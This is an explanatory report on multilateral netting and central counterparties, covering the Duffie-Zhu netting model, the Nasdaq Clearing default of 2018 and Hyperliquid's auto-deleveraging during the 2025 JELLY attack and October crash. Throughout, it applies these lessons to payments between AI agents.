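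Duffie and Zhu (2011), in *Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?*, worked out when the gain from netting across many parties outweighs this loss of netting across classes of contract. In their simplest model, *N* equal participants trade *K* classes of contract with one another. The future values of all positions are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A participant's exposure to a counterparty is the net amount it would be owed, or zero if it would owe. The average exposure on a position with standard deviation *s* is then about 0.4 × *s*.

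Without a CCP, a participant nets all *K* classes with each of its *N* − 1 counterparties. Independent positions partly offset one another, so the standard deviation of their sum grows only with the square root of their number. If a CCP clears one class, *K* − 1 classes remain with each counterparty, and the positions in the cleared class merge into one position with the CCP. Average exposure per participant is therefore:

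- without a CCP: 0.4σ × (*N* − 1)√*K*
- with one class cleared: 0.4σ × [(*N* − 1)√(*K* − 1) + √(*N* − 1)]

The second amount is smaller if √*K* − √(*K* − 1) is greater than 1/√(*N* − 1). Moving √(*K* − 1) to one side and squaring twice turns this into

*K* < *N*² / (4(*N* − 1)).

For two classes, six participants give 36/20, or 1.8, which is too low, and seven give 49/24, or about 2.04. So two classes need at least seven participants, three need at least eleven, and four need at least fifteen. The benefit is tiny at the threshold. With two classes, average exposure falls by less than half a percent with seven participants and by 13% with twenty.

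Duffie and Zhu also found that clearing different classes in separate CCPs always leaves participants more exposed than clearing them all in one.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The theory seemed to count against central clearing for the derivatives markets of 2010. In *Central Clearing of OTC Derivatives*, Cont and Kokholm (2013) apply it to six classes of derivatives of very different sizes. They report that a central counterparty for credit default swaps, which pay out when a borrower defaults, would need at least 461 members to reduce average exposure, but no such market has that many dealers.

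The threshold falls to 54 if a dollar of credit default swaps carries three times the risk of a dollar in the other classes, and to 17 if the classes also have a correlation of 10%. With a correlation of 20% and only twice the risk, it is 11. A riskier class makes up more of the total exposure, so netting it across all members reduces exposure more. Classes that tend to move together offset each other less, so the parties give up less when they split them.

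Cont and Kokholm also simulated a market of twenty dealers, based on the holdings of the ten largest US dealers. Clearing interest rate swaps, by far the largest class, cut total expected exposure by 26% when they assumed that exposures were normally distributed and independent. Adding a second CCP for credit default swaps brought the reduction to 36%, and using one CCP for both brought it to 44%. But a CCP for credit default swaps alone raised exposure by 2%, and when they assumed a correlation of 10% instead of independence, it reduced exposure by only 1%. Their reply undermines the figure of 461 more than the underlying warning, which still holds when a CCP clears only one small class. They also caution that a single CCP for everything, though best for netting, would concentrate systemic and operational risk.

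Whether a CCP helps also depends on the pattern of trade. Garratt and Zimmerman, in *Does central clearing reduce counterparty risk in realistic financial networks?*, extended Duffie and Zhu's analysis to uneven networks and found that a CCP is unlikely to help where a few participants have most of the links. In some intermediate cases, it raises the average exposure but makes exposures less variable, and a cautious participant might accept that tradeoff.

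That result bears on agent payments, which so far form separate stars around single operators. An agent at the edge of a star has only one counterparty, so a CCP can't net its exposures across parties. With two equal classes, the agent's average exposure is proportional to √2 (about 1.41), and clearing one class centrally raises this to 2. The central operator's exposure falls, but by less than 0.42 per edge agent, while each edge agent's exposure rises by 0.59. A CCP would be more useful in a marketplace where many agents buy from and sell to one another.

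### What agents have to net

Fixed debts in the same currency, due at the same time and recorded on one ledger, all belong to a single class, whether A owes $60 for data or for computing time. With only one class, a CCP can't reduce netting across classes, and by Duffie and Zhu's formula it lowers average exposure with as few as three participants. The formula describes derivatives whose value is uncertain, so it is only a rough guide to invoices. Still, it gives a reason not to set up separate CCPs for data and computing, or for each marketplace.

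Veraart and Zhang show that finding the netting that reduces total debt the most is a linear programming problem, which computers can solve quickly even for large networks. However, *Multilateral Clearing on Invoice Graphs* (2026) cites earlier work showing that clearing problems can become computationally hard when the rules limit which settlements are allowed.

Work that an agent has yet to deliver is much harder to net. The data firm in the first section owed its customer a dataset and its supplier $40, and neither debt reduces the other. A price payable on delivery is also not yet due, so cancelling it early would mean paying in advance. If A owes B $60 for a dataset and accepts only $20 worth of it, the agents can cancel only $20 around the loop until someone settles the dispute. If they have already cancelled the full $50 when A finds the fault, A can no longer withhold that money and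 must ask B for a refund.

Payments made in advance create no debts to net, but some agent payment systems still use netting to save on fees. Circle, which issues USDC, runs a *batched settlement* service in which a buyer deposits USDC and then signs an authorisation for each purchase. Circle immediately locks the buyer's money, computes the net change in every participant's balance, and records the result in a single blockchain transaction. Sharing the network fee makes payments as small as a ten-thousandth of a cent practical.

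This netting protects the seller, because the money is already locked, but it doesn't reduce the cash agents need. A seller can't spend what it has earned until the batch settles. With $55 deposited, A could not authorise $100 of payments, even if C's $50 were in the same batch.

The x402 protocol has a similar option. In *Introducing x402 Batch Settlement*, Whiteside, Roscoe and colleagues (2026) describe how a buyer commits funds in escrow and attaches a signed voucher to each request. Each voucher states the running total, which the seller later redeems in one transaction. They call the voucher a cumulative "I owe you", although the escrow backs it. Every voucher is for a payment from buyer to seller, so the scheme adds up many small payments without offsetting any of them.

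A further proposal by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare would introduce real credit. Allen, Whiteside and colleagues outline this deferred payment scheme in *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*. A buyer's agent signs a commitment to pay, the server delivers immediately, and the money moves later, for example in one charge at the end of the day. The delay leaves time for disputes and simplifies the accounts. It also exposes the seller for a day to the risk that its buyers won't pay, and if those buyers are also sellers, their debts can form the chains and loops that netting reduces.

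### Net and gross settlement

Banks have faced the same choice for decades. Under deferred net settlement, payments accumulate during the day, and each bank pays or receives only the difference at the end. Under real-time gross settlement, each payment goes through individually, at once and in full. *Global Evolution of Payment Systems* reports that almost all systems for large payments began with net settlement and later moved to gross settlement, mainly to reduce the risk that a bank fails before it has paid. Banks need more cash under gross settlement, because the net amount due at the end of the day is usually a small part of the total.

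If each of the three agents had to set aside the full amount of its debts before receiving anything, they would need $290 in total. With netting, A needs $50 and B needs $20, while C and the supplier are owed money on net. The wallets hold $85 before A's mistake, which is enough for net settlement but far too little for fully prefunded gross settlement.

Gross settlement needs less than $290 if the agents can reuse incoming money. When the agents got stuck after A's first payment, C was only $5 short of the $50 it owed A. A $5 loan would have let C pay A, A pay B, and B pay C. C could then have paid the supplier and repaid the loan. *Multilateral Clearing on Invoice Graphs* treats such cash injections as the alternative when netting is unavailable or insufficient. They require a lender willing to risk another agent failing before the loan is repaid.

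Central banks' payment systems for euros and yen include "liquidity-saving mechanisms". According to *Liquidity saving in real-time gross settlement systems*, these reduce the need for cash without bringing back credit risk between banks. One such method holds payments in a queue and simultaneously releases a group that offset one another. In the three-agent example, A would send $60, B $80 and C $50 at the same time. A would need only $10 from its own wallet and B only $20, and nobody would have to borrow or split an invoice. A blockchain could do this in one transaction that completes either every transfer or none.

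Such a queue depends on agents submitting their payments, and a careful agent has reasons to hold back. *AI Agents for Cash Management in Payment Systems* (2025), published by the Bank of Canada, tested one of ChatGPT's reasoning models on simulated payment decisions with sudden cash shortages and competing priorities. Without special training, the model closely followed the practice of prudent cash managers, keeping a reserve and prioritizing payments. This is sensible for one participant, but if every agent in a loop keeps a reserve until others have paid, they can bring about the standstill that Veraart and Zhang describe.

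Instant payment removes credit exposure only if delivery is also instant. A supplier that has already done the work is exposed to its customer until the money arrives, however fast the payment system is.

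## Nasdaq Clearing in 2018: a shared default fund that was used

In the three-agent network, a central counterparty (CCP) could confine the damage to A only if it had $40 to make up what A failed to pay. Real CCPs have little money of their own. They collect most of what they need from their members in advance, and their rules fix the order in which they spend it. In September 2018, a default at Nasdaq Clearing, a Swedish CCP, used up all of the defaulter's collateral and about two thirds of a fund that the other members had paid into.

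### The default waterfall

CCPs mostly clear derivatives such as futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. Suppose one member buys 1,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) of next year's electricity from another at €40 per MWh, with a CCP between them. The next day, the price falls to €38. The buyer has lost €2,000 and must pay it to the CCP, which passes it on to the seller. CCPs usually collect this payment, called variation margin, every day so that losses don't build up over the life of a contract.

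The price then drops to €30, and the buyer cannot pay the €8,000 now due. The CCP still owes the seller that amount. It now also holds the buyer's side of the contract and will lose more if the price keeps falling, so it looks for another member to take that side over. The best offer is €29, which costs the CCP another €1,000 and brings its loss to €9,000.

Initial margin, the collateral each member posts when it opens a position, is meant for this situation. The CCP sets it to cover a large price move during the time it would need to close the position. If the margin is too small, the CCP moves down the waterfall. The amounts in this table are invented, but the order is typical.

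| Resource | Who pays | Amount | Loss still uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial margin | The defaulter | €5,000 | €4,000 |
| The defaulter's default fund contribution | The defaulter | €500 | €3,500 |
| The CCP's own capital | The CCP's owners | €500 | €3,000 |
| Other members' default fund contributions | All surviving members | €2,500 | €500 |
| Cash calls or haircuts on gains | Surviving members | €500 | €0 |

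The last row is money the CCP does not yet hold. In a cash call, it demands further payments from the surviving members. In a haircut, it keeps part of the gains it owes them, so the seller in the example would receive €7,500 instead of €8,000. *Clearing risks in OTC derivatives markets* (2018), published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, notes that these powers let a CCP keep operating after it has lost its own capital, as long as members keep sharing the losses.

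If nobody will take over the defaulter's position, many CCPs can tear up contracts, ending them at a price the CCP sets. Cross (2021), in *Examining the Causes of Historical Failures of Central Counterparties*, calls this a last resort and warns that it can severely damage confidence if members consider it unfair.

International standards also require the prefunded resources to be large enough to absorb the default of the two members that would cause the biggest losses, a rule known as "cover 2". Some simpler CCPs need to cover only one. *Standard 4 Credit risk*, from New Zealand's financial markets regulator, the FMA, applies both versions to "extreme but plausible market conditions". The protection therefore depends on which price moves a CCP considers plausible.

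### One trader's bet on two electricity prices

Einar Aas, a Norwegian trader, bet that Nordic and German electricity prices would move closer together. He traded futures on Nasdaq Oslo, an exchange that clears its trades through Nasdaq Clearing. He was the only private individual among the clearing members in Nasdaq Clearing's commodity market.

The BIS's *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018) describes how Nasdaq Clearing set Aas's initial margin. It started from the largest two-day price moves of the previous year, added a quarter of the very largest, and then applied a 50% discount because it expected German and Nordic prices to keep moving in parallel. The discount is a form of netting, since a gain on one set of contracts would normally offset a loss on the other. But Aas was betting on the gap between the two prices, so in giving the discount Nasdaq assumed away part of the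 risk he was taking. He also paid no surcharge for size, although his position was a large share of a shrinking market.

Nasdaq Clearing's *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018), a set of answers to its members, gives the price history for the next year's contracts. From 2011 until September 2018, the gap had never changed by more than €1.60 in a day, and the margin covered a change of about €4. In the first week of September, the gap widened every day, by €2.65 in total, and Aas met every margin call. On Monday 10 September, it widened by €5.56. The BIS attributes the move to weather forecasts and a change in German carbon policy.

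Nasdaq Clearing demanded more margin that day, and Aas could not pay in full. At 8:20 the next morning, it declared him in default. To try to avoid moving the market further, it then held a closed auction, inviting four of its 166 commodity members that it thought could bid on a large part of the position. The winning bid left a loss of €114 million beyond Aas's collateral.

Nasdaq Clearing declined to tell its members the size of the position or the result of the auction. Judging by its other figures, the sale itself seems to have been expensive. The price moved €1.56 per MWh more than the margin covered, so a €114 million loss from that excess alone would have required a position of about 73 million MWh. That is more than 13 times the Nordic power, and about 135 times the German power, that Nasdaq Clearing cleared on an average day early that month. This is only a rough check, because a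 portfolio can contain contracts whose prices move by different amounts.

Nasdaq Clearing's own capital covered the first €7 million of the loss. The other members' commodity default fund, which held €166 million, covered the remaining €107 million. Nasdaq Clearing did not need its further resources, which included 200 million Swedish kronor (about €19 million) of "senior" capital and a general fund shared with its other clearing services.

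The members then had to refill the fund. On Thursday 13 September, Nasdaq Clearing asked each of them for about 68.2% of its previous contribution, and by Monday they had all paid. Statkraft, a Norwegian power company that had no part in Aas's default, paid EUR 5m (Statkraft, *EUR 5m to default fund*, 2018).

The members' final losses were much smaller. Nasdaq Clearing later estimated them at SEK 250–350 million, or roughly €24–33 million at the exchange rate of the time. It had paid members about €20 million, and its rules gave members first claim on anything it recovered from Aas.

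### A black swan or a weak margin model?

In a statement carried by Mondo Visione, Nasdaq called the price move a true "Black Swan" event, 17 times larger than a normal daily change. The margin it required covered two and a half times the largest change since 2011, so the forecast was not obviously reckless. The lack of a surcharge for large positions is harder to defend, because a CCP can see in advance that one trader holds much of a small market and can know, without predicting the weather, that such a position will be expensive to sell.

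The result is also hard to reconcile with the cover 2 rule. Finansinspektionen's *Warning and administrative fine* (2021), the main decision by Sweden's financial regulator, describes Aas as a relatively minor member, and his portfolio accounted for less than 5% of the initial margin in Nasdaq's commodity clearing. A second loss of the same size before the members refilled the fund would have used up the rest of it and all the senior capital, plus about €36 million of the general fund. Finansinspektionen's *Investigation concerning risk management* (2021) found deficiencies in the margin calculation and the size of the default fund. The regulator closed that case because Nasdaq Clearing had a plan to correct them.

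In the main decision, Nasdaq Clearing received a warning and a fine of SEK 300 million. It had required minimum capital for each category of member, but had not tied the requirement to each member's risk. It also had not limited the size of a member's exposure, and it had checked members' finances once a year, using their latest annual reports.

Finansinspektionen also found that the auction had not disposed of Aas's portfolio. Nasdaq Clearing had auctioned new contracts that mirrored his, so gains on one set would offset losses on the other, and it kept both sets until June 2019. By its own estimate, it should have been able to close most of the original contracts in two to four days. Nasdaq Clearing argued that the two portfolios formed a perfect hedge, but the regulator disagreed because the contracts had different terms and paid out at different times. It found that press releases describing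 the portfolio as "closed out" had given members the wrong impression.

The decision also covered an error in currency settings from 2015, which left margins about €50 million too low on one day in November 2018. Finansinspektionen (2021) clarified that it had not established a connection between this error and Aas's default, although some press reports had linked them.

Nasdaq Clearing appealed. It accepted that improvements were possible but maintained that its system had worked, as Buli reported for Reuters. Stockholm's administrative court of appeal upheld the warning and reduced the fine to SEK 250 million, and in 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court declined to hear a further appeal. By then, Nasdaq Clearing had stopped admitting private individuals, introduced exposure limits, and begun collecting financial data from members every quarter.

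Its claim that the system worked is partly right. The market stayed open, all the members paid, and no other member is known to have failed as a result. But containing one minor member's default took money from firms across the market. The Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, argues in *Measures needed for a safer and more efficient infrastructure* (2019) that members who add to the risk of major liquidation costs should contribute capital in advance to cover them.

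### Lehman Brothers and Hong Kong

The much bigger default of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008 cost the other members of the London clearinghouse LCH nothing. LCH held 66,390 of Lehman's interest rate swaps, with a face value of $9 trillion. According to the BIS, closing them out used about a third of Lehman's margin. Because the portfolio was fairly balanced and the swap market was even larger, LCH could reduce its risk with offsetting trades and hold orderly auctions over several weeks. Aas's position was far smaller but lopsided and hard to sell.

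The Hong Kong crisis of 1987 shows what can happen without a shared fund. The Hong Kong Futures Guarantee Corporation guaranteed trades in stock index futures, but its members had not paid into such a fund. Cross reports that one trader and a few associates held more than half of all the contracts betting on a rise. On Monday 19 October, the index fell about 11%, more than the initial margin of roughly 8%. The futures exchange immediately called for extra margin and collected over 96% of it. That night, the US stock market crashed, and Hong Kong closed its markets for the rest of the week. Nearly 30% of the margin owed on contracts from the previous day's calls went unpaid, a shortfall exceeding the corporation's total resources.

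Cancelling the contracts would have made matters worse. Many traders who had sold futures also owned the underlying shares, as a hedge. Cancelling their futures above the market price would have caused them losses and forced them to sell the shares into a falling market.

The rescue created a shared fund after the event. According to the Hong Kong Government's *Government Credit Facility for the Futures Market* (1988), major brokers and the corporation's shareholders offered loans of up to HK$1 billion, and the government offered the same amount. The government and three banks also provided a HK$2 billion standby facility, which the corporation never needed. When trading resumed on 26 October, index futures fell 44% and 45 brokers defaulted. The corporation sued 33 firms for about HK$1.8 billion, a minister told the British parliament (Hansard, 1987).

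In *Central counterparties in crisis*, Cox calls this the only known successful resolution of a CCP, meaning that the authorities kept a failing one in operation. It relied on a government that had money and the power to bring the brokers and banks together within days. Such help may still be needed when there is a default fund, but the fund settles in advance much of the argument over who pays for a loss.

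### Margin calls when cash is scarce

A CCP protects itself by collecting cash from its members as margin, and it collects the most when prices move sharply. Losses raise variation margin, and greater volatility can also raise initial margin. After Britain voted to leave the European Union in June 2016, margin calls at five large CCPs came to around $27 billion, five times the daily average of the previous year. Members who sell assets to raise cash can push prices down and trigger further calls. *Clearing risks in OTC derivatives markets* describes this feedback loop but notes that the 2016 calls did not cause widespread turmoil.

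The Chicago Mercantile Exchange came closer to failure in 1987. Kiff's *History of Central Counterparty Failures and Near-Failures* reproduces an International Monetary Fund account of the morning when the exchange had to complete $2.5 billion in variation margin payments. One large broker had not yet sent $1 billion. The exchange's bank advanced $400 million minutes before trading opened, and the exchange later made members' payments automatic.

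Nasdaq Clearing's response in 2018 also drained cash from its members. It raised margins after the default and gave them one weekend to refill the fund, so firms that had already lost money had to find more. These measures protected the CCP against another default but could have made one more likely.

One response is to base initial margin on a long price history that includes earlier crises, so that it starts higher and rises less in a new one. The BIS lists a sufficiently long time horizon among the existing guidelines for setting margin. Using a long history smooths initial margin calls but ties up more money in quiet years. It cannot smooth variation margin, because members whose positions gained are owed the full price change.

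### Who has a reason to be careful?

A default fund can also encourage risk-taking, because a trader keeps the profit if a large bet succeeds, while the other members bear part of the loss if it fails badly enough. Those members can lose money even if they are careful themselves. In December 2013, a small South Korean broker defaulted because of a trading error, and the BIS's *CCP failures* (2018) reports that the surviving members absorbed more than $40 million. An agent that misread a price list could cause the same kind of loss in a shared fund for agents.

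The waterfall counters this incentive by using the defaulter's money first. The larger the initial margin, the less risk a member can pass to others. Within days of Aas's default, Nasdaq Clearing raised its margins with the stated aim of moving risk from the default fund back to the owner of each portfolio. The other members also have a reason to watch how the CCP manages risk, since their own money is at stake, but they may not see enough to do so. Nasdaq Clearing's members couldn't learn the size of Aas's position even after they had paid for his default. And because 166 members share the cost of mistakes, each has only a small incentive to investigate.

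The CCP can see the positions, so its own incentives matter more. Suppose a member has missed a payment, and declaring it in default now would cost €10 million. If the CCP waits, the loss is equally likely to disappear because prices recover or to grow to €30 million. Waiting costs €15 million on average, so the CCP should act now. But if it has only €10 million of equity and no default fund, its owners cannot lose more than that. Waiting then costs them €5 million on average, compared with €10 million for acting now.

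Research by Bignon and Vuillemey, which Cross summarises, suggests that this happened in Paris in 1974. The commodity clearinghouse CLAM had no default fund, and its largest member, Nataf, held 56% of all open positions when sugar prices collapsed. Nataf had failed to meet its margin requirements by 25 November, but CLAM let it keep registering trades until 2 December. CLAM then had the market closed and tried to settle contracts at an average of earlier, higher prices, at which Nataf would not have been in default. Traders on the other side offered to take over Nataf's position, but CLAM refused, although accepting would have cost it less than a third of its equity. A court later ruled the closure unlawful, and CLAM never reopened.

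This is evidence that a CCP should have a substantial amount to lose, but it comes from a single failure, in a clearinghouse without a default fund, and doesn't establish how much. European rules require a CCP to put 25% of its own minimum capital into the waterfall, which for Nasdaq Clearing meant SEK 129 million. It had put in SEK 145 million, of which SEK 70 million (€7 million) was to be used before the commodity members' fund. It lost all of that €7 million, which was about 6% of the total loss.

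Any loss above €7 million would have used up this layer, so by the arithmetic above Nasdaq Clearing had a reason to delay, but it declared the default the next morning. Its reputation and regulatory duties may explain this. The risk to its senior capital may too, since it would have lost that capital if the commodity members' fund had run out. In September 2018 it raised the first layer to SEK 200 million for 90 days, and in December it extended the increase until further notice (Nasdaq Clearing, 2018).

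### When the central counterparty itself fails

A CCP replaces many small exposures with a large exposure to one institution. Clearing tends to concentrate because netting works best when everyone uses the same CCP, and in 2018 some types of derivatives had only one. Five member banks typically supplied about half of a CCP's prefunded resources for credit derivatives, so only a few firms were expected to cover a large loss, and they might be in trouble at the same time.

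Clearinghouses have seldom failed. The BIS counted three cases in the 50 years to 2018, in Paris, Kuala Lumpur and Hong Kong. But the effects can last, and Cross reports that trading volumes were still more than 95% lower a year after the default in Kuala Lumpur.

Cross concludes that modern risk management and stronger supervision have largely dealt with the causes of these failures. The Nasdaq case supports this only in part. Because the default funds were separate, members who cleared only shares or bonds did not share Aas's loss, and the layers behind the commodity fund were still intact. But Nasdaq Clearing's checks on members were still inadequate four years after it received its European authorisation in 2014. Authorities now also prepare for a CCP's failure. In Sweden, where Nasdaq Clearing is the only CCP, the Swedish National Debt Office must draw up a plan every year, as its *New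 resolution plan for central counterparties as of 18 June* explains.

### What a waterfall would need among agents

The waterfall works only if the CCP can identify its members. Even regulated markets have trouble with this. In Kuala Lumpur in 1984, the clearinghouse asked a broker to restrict one client's trading, and the client moved his business to five other brokers. An operator can open new wallets far more easily than that client could change brokers, and Ling and colleagues found large clusters of linked wallets in existing agent payments. A marketplace would have to admit operators instead of wallets and add up the exposures of all the agents each operator runs. Otherwise an operator could abandon one agent's debts and return with another agent.

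Daily prices are a harder requirement to meet. Nasdaq Clearing could calculate Aas's loss within hours because power futures trade every day. A half-finished dataset has no market price, and its buyer may not know what it is worth until it arrives. The amount of an ordinary invoice stays at $60, but the debtor may pay none of it, so margin that covered the worst case would also be $60. The buyer would in effect be paying in advance, which would make credit pointless. Setting a smaller margin would require estimating how likely each operator is to default, and few operators have a long enough record with agents for that.

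An auction also needs bidders who can take over what the defaulter leaves behind. Nasdaq Clearing invited four bidders to its auction of standard contracts and still lost heavily. A defaulting agent's unused computing time might attract buyers, since one customer can use it as well as another. A custom research job would be much harder to pass on, because a new agent would have to check the existing work and might prefer to start again.

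Finally, the later layers depend on members paying when they are called on for more money. Nasdaq Clearing's members refilled the fund in four days, but Hong Kong's guarantor had to sue. A payment system can take money that an agent has already locked up, but it cannot collect more than the agent's wallet holds unless the operator has a legal duty to pay and assets a court can reach. Software can enforce haircuts without a court because it only has to pay winners less than they are owed. Some crypto exchanges already allocate losses automatically.

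## Hyperliquid in 2025: an automated backstop under attack and in a crash

Hyperliquid is a crypto exchange that uses software, rather than a court or an auction, to allocate losses. *Public Trader Identity* (2026) describes it as the largest decentralised exchange for perpetual futures. Trading never stops, and software does much of it. In a sample from the Bitcoin market, traders placed and cancelled hundreds of orders within about a fifth of a second. Anyone can see every trade and position, but the records identify traders only by wallet, and one person may control several wallets. If an account's balance falls below zero, Hyperliquid has no identified owner to sue for the shortfall. A marketplace of AI agents with prefunded wallets would have much the same problem.

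A perpetual future is a bet on the price of an asset, with no expiry date. A long position gains when the price rises, and a short position gains when it falls. Every long has a matching short, so one side's gains are the other side's losses. Traders can take positions much larger than their collateral. A trader's leverage is the size of the position divided by the value of the account.

### From collateral to auto-deleveraging

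Suppose a token trades at $100 and Hyperliquid allows up to 10x leverage. A trader deposits $1,000 and takes a long position in 100 tokens, worth $10,000. Under the rules in Hyperliquid's *Liquidations*, the account must keep a maintenance margin of 5% of the position's value. The table applies these rules as the price falls.

| Price falls below | Left in the account | What Hyperliquid does |
|---|---|---|
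| $94.74 | $474 | Tries to sell the position on the open market |
| $93.10 | $310 | Lets a shared vault take over the position and the remaining collateral |
| $90 | Nothing | Closes the position against traders who have gained |

The vault is part of a larger pool called HLP, where users deposit money for a share of the profits. The vault keeps the collateral that comes with each position it takes over, so these takeovers are profitable on average. HLP's depositors join voluntarily, whereas Nasdaq Clearing required its members to pay into the default fund.

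The last step is auto-deleveraging. Hyperliquid's *Auto-deleveraging* explains that when an account's value turns negative, the exchange ranks the traders on the other side by unrealised profit and leverage. Starting at the top, it closes their positions at the previous mark price, the reference price it uses to value accounts. If the price in the example drops from $91 to $88 before the vault has stepped in, the account is $200 short. Closing the position at $91 instead leaves the account with $100. A trader with the matching short position gives up the last $3 of profit on each token, or $300 in total. Users with no open positions never share a loss.

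*Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) traces the method to the exchange Huobi in 2015 and estimates that well over 95% of trading in perpetual futures happens on exchanges with a similar ranking. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues, 2026) explains that these exchanges don't settle losses later, as a conventional clearinghouse can, because users can withdraw their money at any time. If an exchange took days to decide who should pay, many users would withdraw first, and the loss would fall on those who remained.

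### The attack on the vault

A fund that takes over failing positions at a known point limits what any trader can lose. Traders still lose their collateral, which normally gives them a reason to be careful. That reason disappears if they gain more from the price move through another wallet or on another exchange, leaving the fund with the loss. The danger is greatest with thinly traded tokens, because one trader's position can be too large for the fund to sell without moving the price against itself.

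The trader who attacked Hyperliquid's vault on 26 March 2025 stood to profit, unlike Einar Aas, who lost his own money along with other people's when his default hit Nasdaq Clearing. The trader used several accounts to leave the vault with a short position of 392 million JELLY, a little-known token whose price was rising. FXStreet (2025) reported an unrealised profit of $8.2 million for the trader and a potential loss of $12 million for the vault. Users speculated that a further rise in the token's price could wipe out the vault. Auto-deleveraging could not be relied on to protect the vault's depositors, because it starts only when an account's value is negative. An account that can draw on the whole vault reaches that point only after the vault's money is gone.

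Hyperliquid's validators, who run the computers that confirm its transactions, voted to remove the JELLY contract. They closed all positions at $0.0095, the price at which one of the trader's accounts had opened its short. The vault made $703,000 at that price.

The forced closure caused losses for traders with long positions, and Hyperliquid soon announced that its foundation would refund them. According to The Defiant, Hyperliquid promised to compensate them as if their positions had closed at $0.037555, about four times the validators' price. At $0.037555 the vault would have lost about $10.3 million, close to the temporary $10 million loss that The Defiant reported. The refunds moved part of this cost from the traders to the foundation.

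Blockworks' *A perp too far* uses the term "validator put", coined by the firm Galois Capital, for the implicit promise that validators will step in if the vault loses too much. Depositors then collect the profits in normal times, and someone else bears the worst losses. But letting the losses grow would also have been harmful. An analyst quoted in Blockworks' *HyperLiquid faced a 'tough situation'* described the choice as between eroding depositors' confidence and overriding the market price.

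Hyperliquid then formalised part of the intervention. AMBCrypto reported that validators now vote on the blockchain to delist a contract, with votes weighted by the tokens they have staked, and that the software carries out the decision once enough of them agree. The vote is visible and its execution is automatic, but people still have to judge whether a price move is an attack.

In a later episode involving the token FARTCOIN, a trader lost about $3 million on Hyperliquid but may have made more elsewhere, according to the security firm PeckShield. Index.vn reported that PeckShield believed the trader had deliberately triggered auto-deleveraging, so that the vault took losses while selected short positions gained. Auto-deleveraging, a further layer of defence, can therefore become part of an attack.

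### The crash of October 2025

On 10 October 2025, a US threat of 100% tariffs on China set off a fall in markets worldwide. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) reports that more than $19 billion in leveraged crypto positions were liquidated in about a day. Roughly $16 billion of these were long positions, according to CoinDesk (2025). Bitcoin fell to $106,560, and some smaller tokens lost more than 75% of their value.

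Hyperliquid accounted for $10.31 billion of liquidations, compared with $4.65 billion at Bybit and $2.41 billion at Binance, according to CoinGlass data published by LongPort. CoinGlass warned that Binance reports its liquidations more slowly, so the comparison probably overstates Hyperliquid's share.

Hyperliquid's defences took effect in the planned order. Its software first tried to sell failing positions on the open market, but there were too few buyers. The HLP vault then took over positions and their collateral, and sold them as prices recovered. How Crypto Works, an online guide, reports that the vault earned more than $40 million, a return of about 10% in a day. The exchange also had to auto-deleverage accounts that used one pool of collateral for several positions, for the first time in more than two years.

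Chitra reconstructed the worst 12 minutes, from 21:16 to 21:27 UTC, when Hyperliquid liquidated $2.1 billion of positions. Auto-deleveraging ran in 16 waves and forced 34,983 closures across 19,337 wallets. The exchange stayed open and ended with no unpaid debts.

Traders with long positions took most of the losses and lost their collateral. More than 6,300 wallets lost a total of over $1.23 billion, according to blockchain analysts cited by LongPort. The traders the exchange auto-deleveraged had mostly been winning, and many still made a profit. CoinDesk found that the 100 most successful traders on Hyperliquid gained a total of $1.69 billion.

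The fall was partly a chain reaction of forced sales. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, a 2026 study of Hyperliquid's trade log, calls the process "subcritical", meaning that each liquidation directly caused fewer than one further liquidation on average. Such a chain reaction dies out unless outside pressure restarts it. The tariff news was a shock that hit every crypto exchange at once.

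### The dispute over fairness

Traders complained that Hyperliquid had closed even cautious positions. One said that an account with only 1.2x leverage could have lost its whole position, according to a Blockworks newsletter. The same newsletter quoted a defence from a commentator named Colkitt, who argued that if prices move far enough, an exchange eventually has to close everyone's positions.

A forced closure can hurt a trader even at a fair price. Suppose a trader holds $1 million of ether and an equally large short position in a similar token, so that a fall in both would cost little. If the exchange closes the short during a crash, the trader still holds the ether but has lost the protection against its fall. The law firm Seward & Kissel warns that losing a hedge like this can cause the rest of the portfolio to be liquidated.

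Chitra first estimated that Hyperliquid took about $650 million more than necessary from winning traders. Hyperliquid's founder, Jeff Yan, accused him of spreading lies, according to Protos' *Outdated algorithm caused $650M excess losses on Hyperliquid, report*. Critics pointed out that auto-deleveraging takes only profits and returns a trader's collateral. Chitra corrected the paper, which now estimates that winners lost $60.1 million when $15.1 million would have been enough. The excess is $45.0 million, or up to $51.7 million if the closed positions are valued a few seconds later.

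These figures compare what winners had after each wave with what they would have had if Hyperliquid had left their positions open. The $15.1 million is the gap between the market price and the price of each forced closure, multiplied by the number of contracts. Chitra also estimates that the losing accounts had a total shortfall of $100.1 million, which is more than the winners lost. So the finding of an excess depends heavily on the benchmark.

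How the traders whose positions were closed fared also depends on when one measures. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (Campbell, Hey and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Jia and co-authors which found that Hyperliquid had closed short positions near the market's low. Prices then recovered, so many of these traders did better than if they had kept their positions. Results varied between traders because the closures came in several waves. Nobody could have known during the crash which closures would prove lucky, so these results don't settle whether the rule was fair.

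The way the burden was distributed is easier to criticise. In Chitra's reconstruction, the worst-hit winner in a wave lost about 75% on average. Dividing the closures in proportion to position size would have reduced this to about 12%.

### Choosing whose position to close

Suppose three traders, P, Q and R, are each short 100 tokens at a price of $90. Their accounts are worth $900, $1,800 and $9,000, so their leverage is 10, 5 and 1. The exchange has to close short positions totaling 100 tokens. If all three have made the same percentage profit, leverage alone decides their place in the queue.

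| Rule | P loses | Q loses | R loses | Price rise that would empty the weakest account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue | 100 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Same percentage for everyone | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 15% |
| Levelling | 66.7 | 33.3 | 0 | 30% |

Levelling reduces the highest leverage first, until it has closed enough positions. It leaves P and Q both with leverage of about 3.3, whereas the queue closes P's whole position and leaves Q's leverage at 5. Campbell and colleagues prove that levelling minimises the exchange's risk of future shortfalls when traders hold a single asset with separate collateral.

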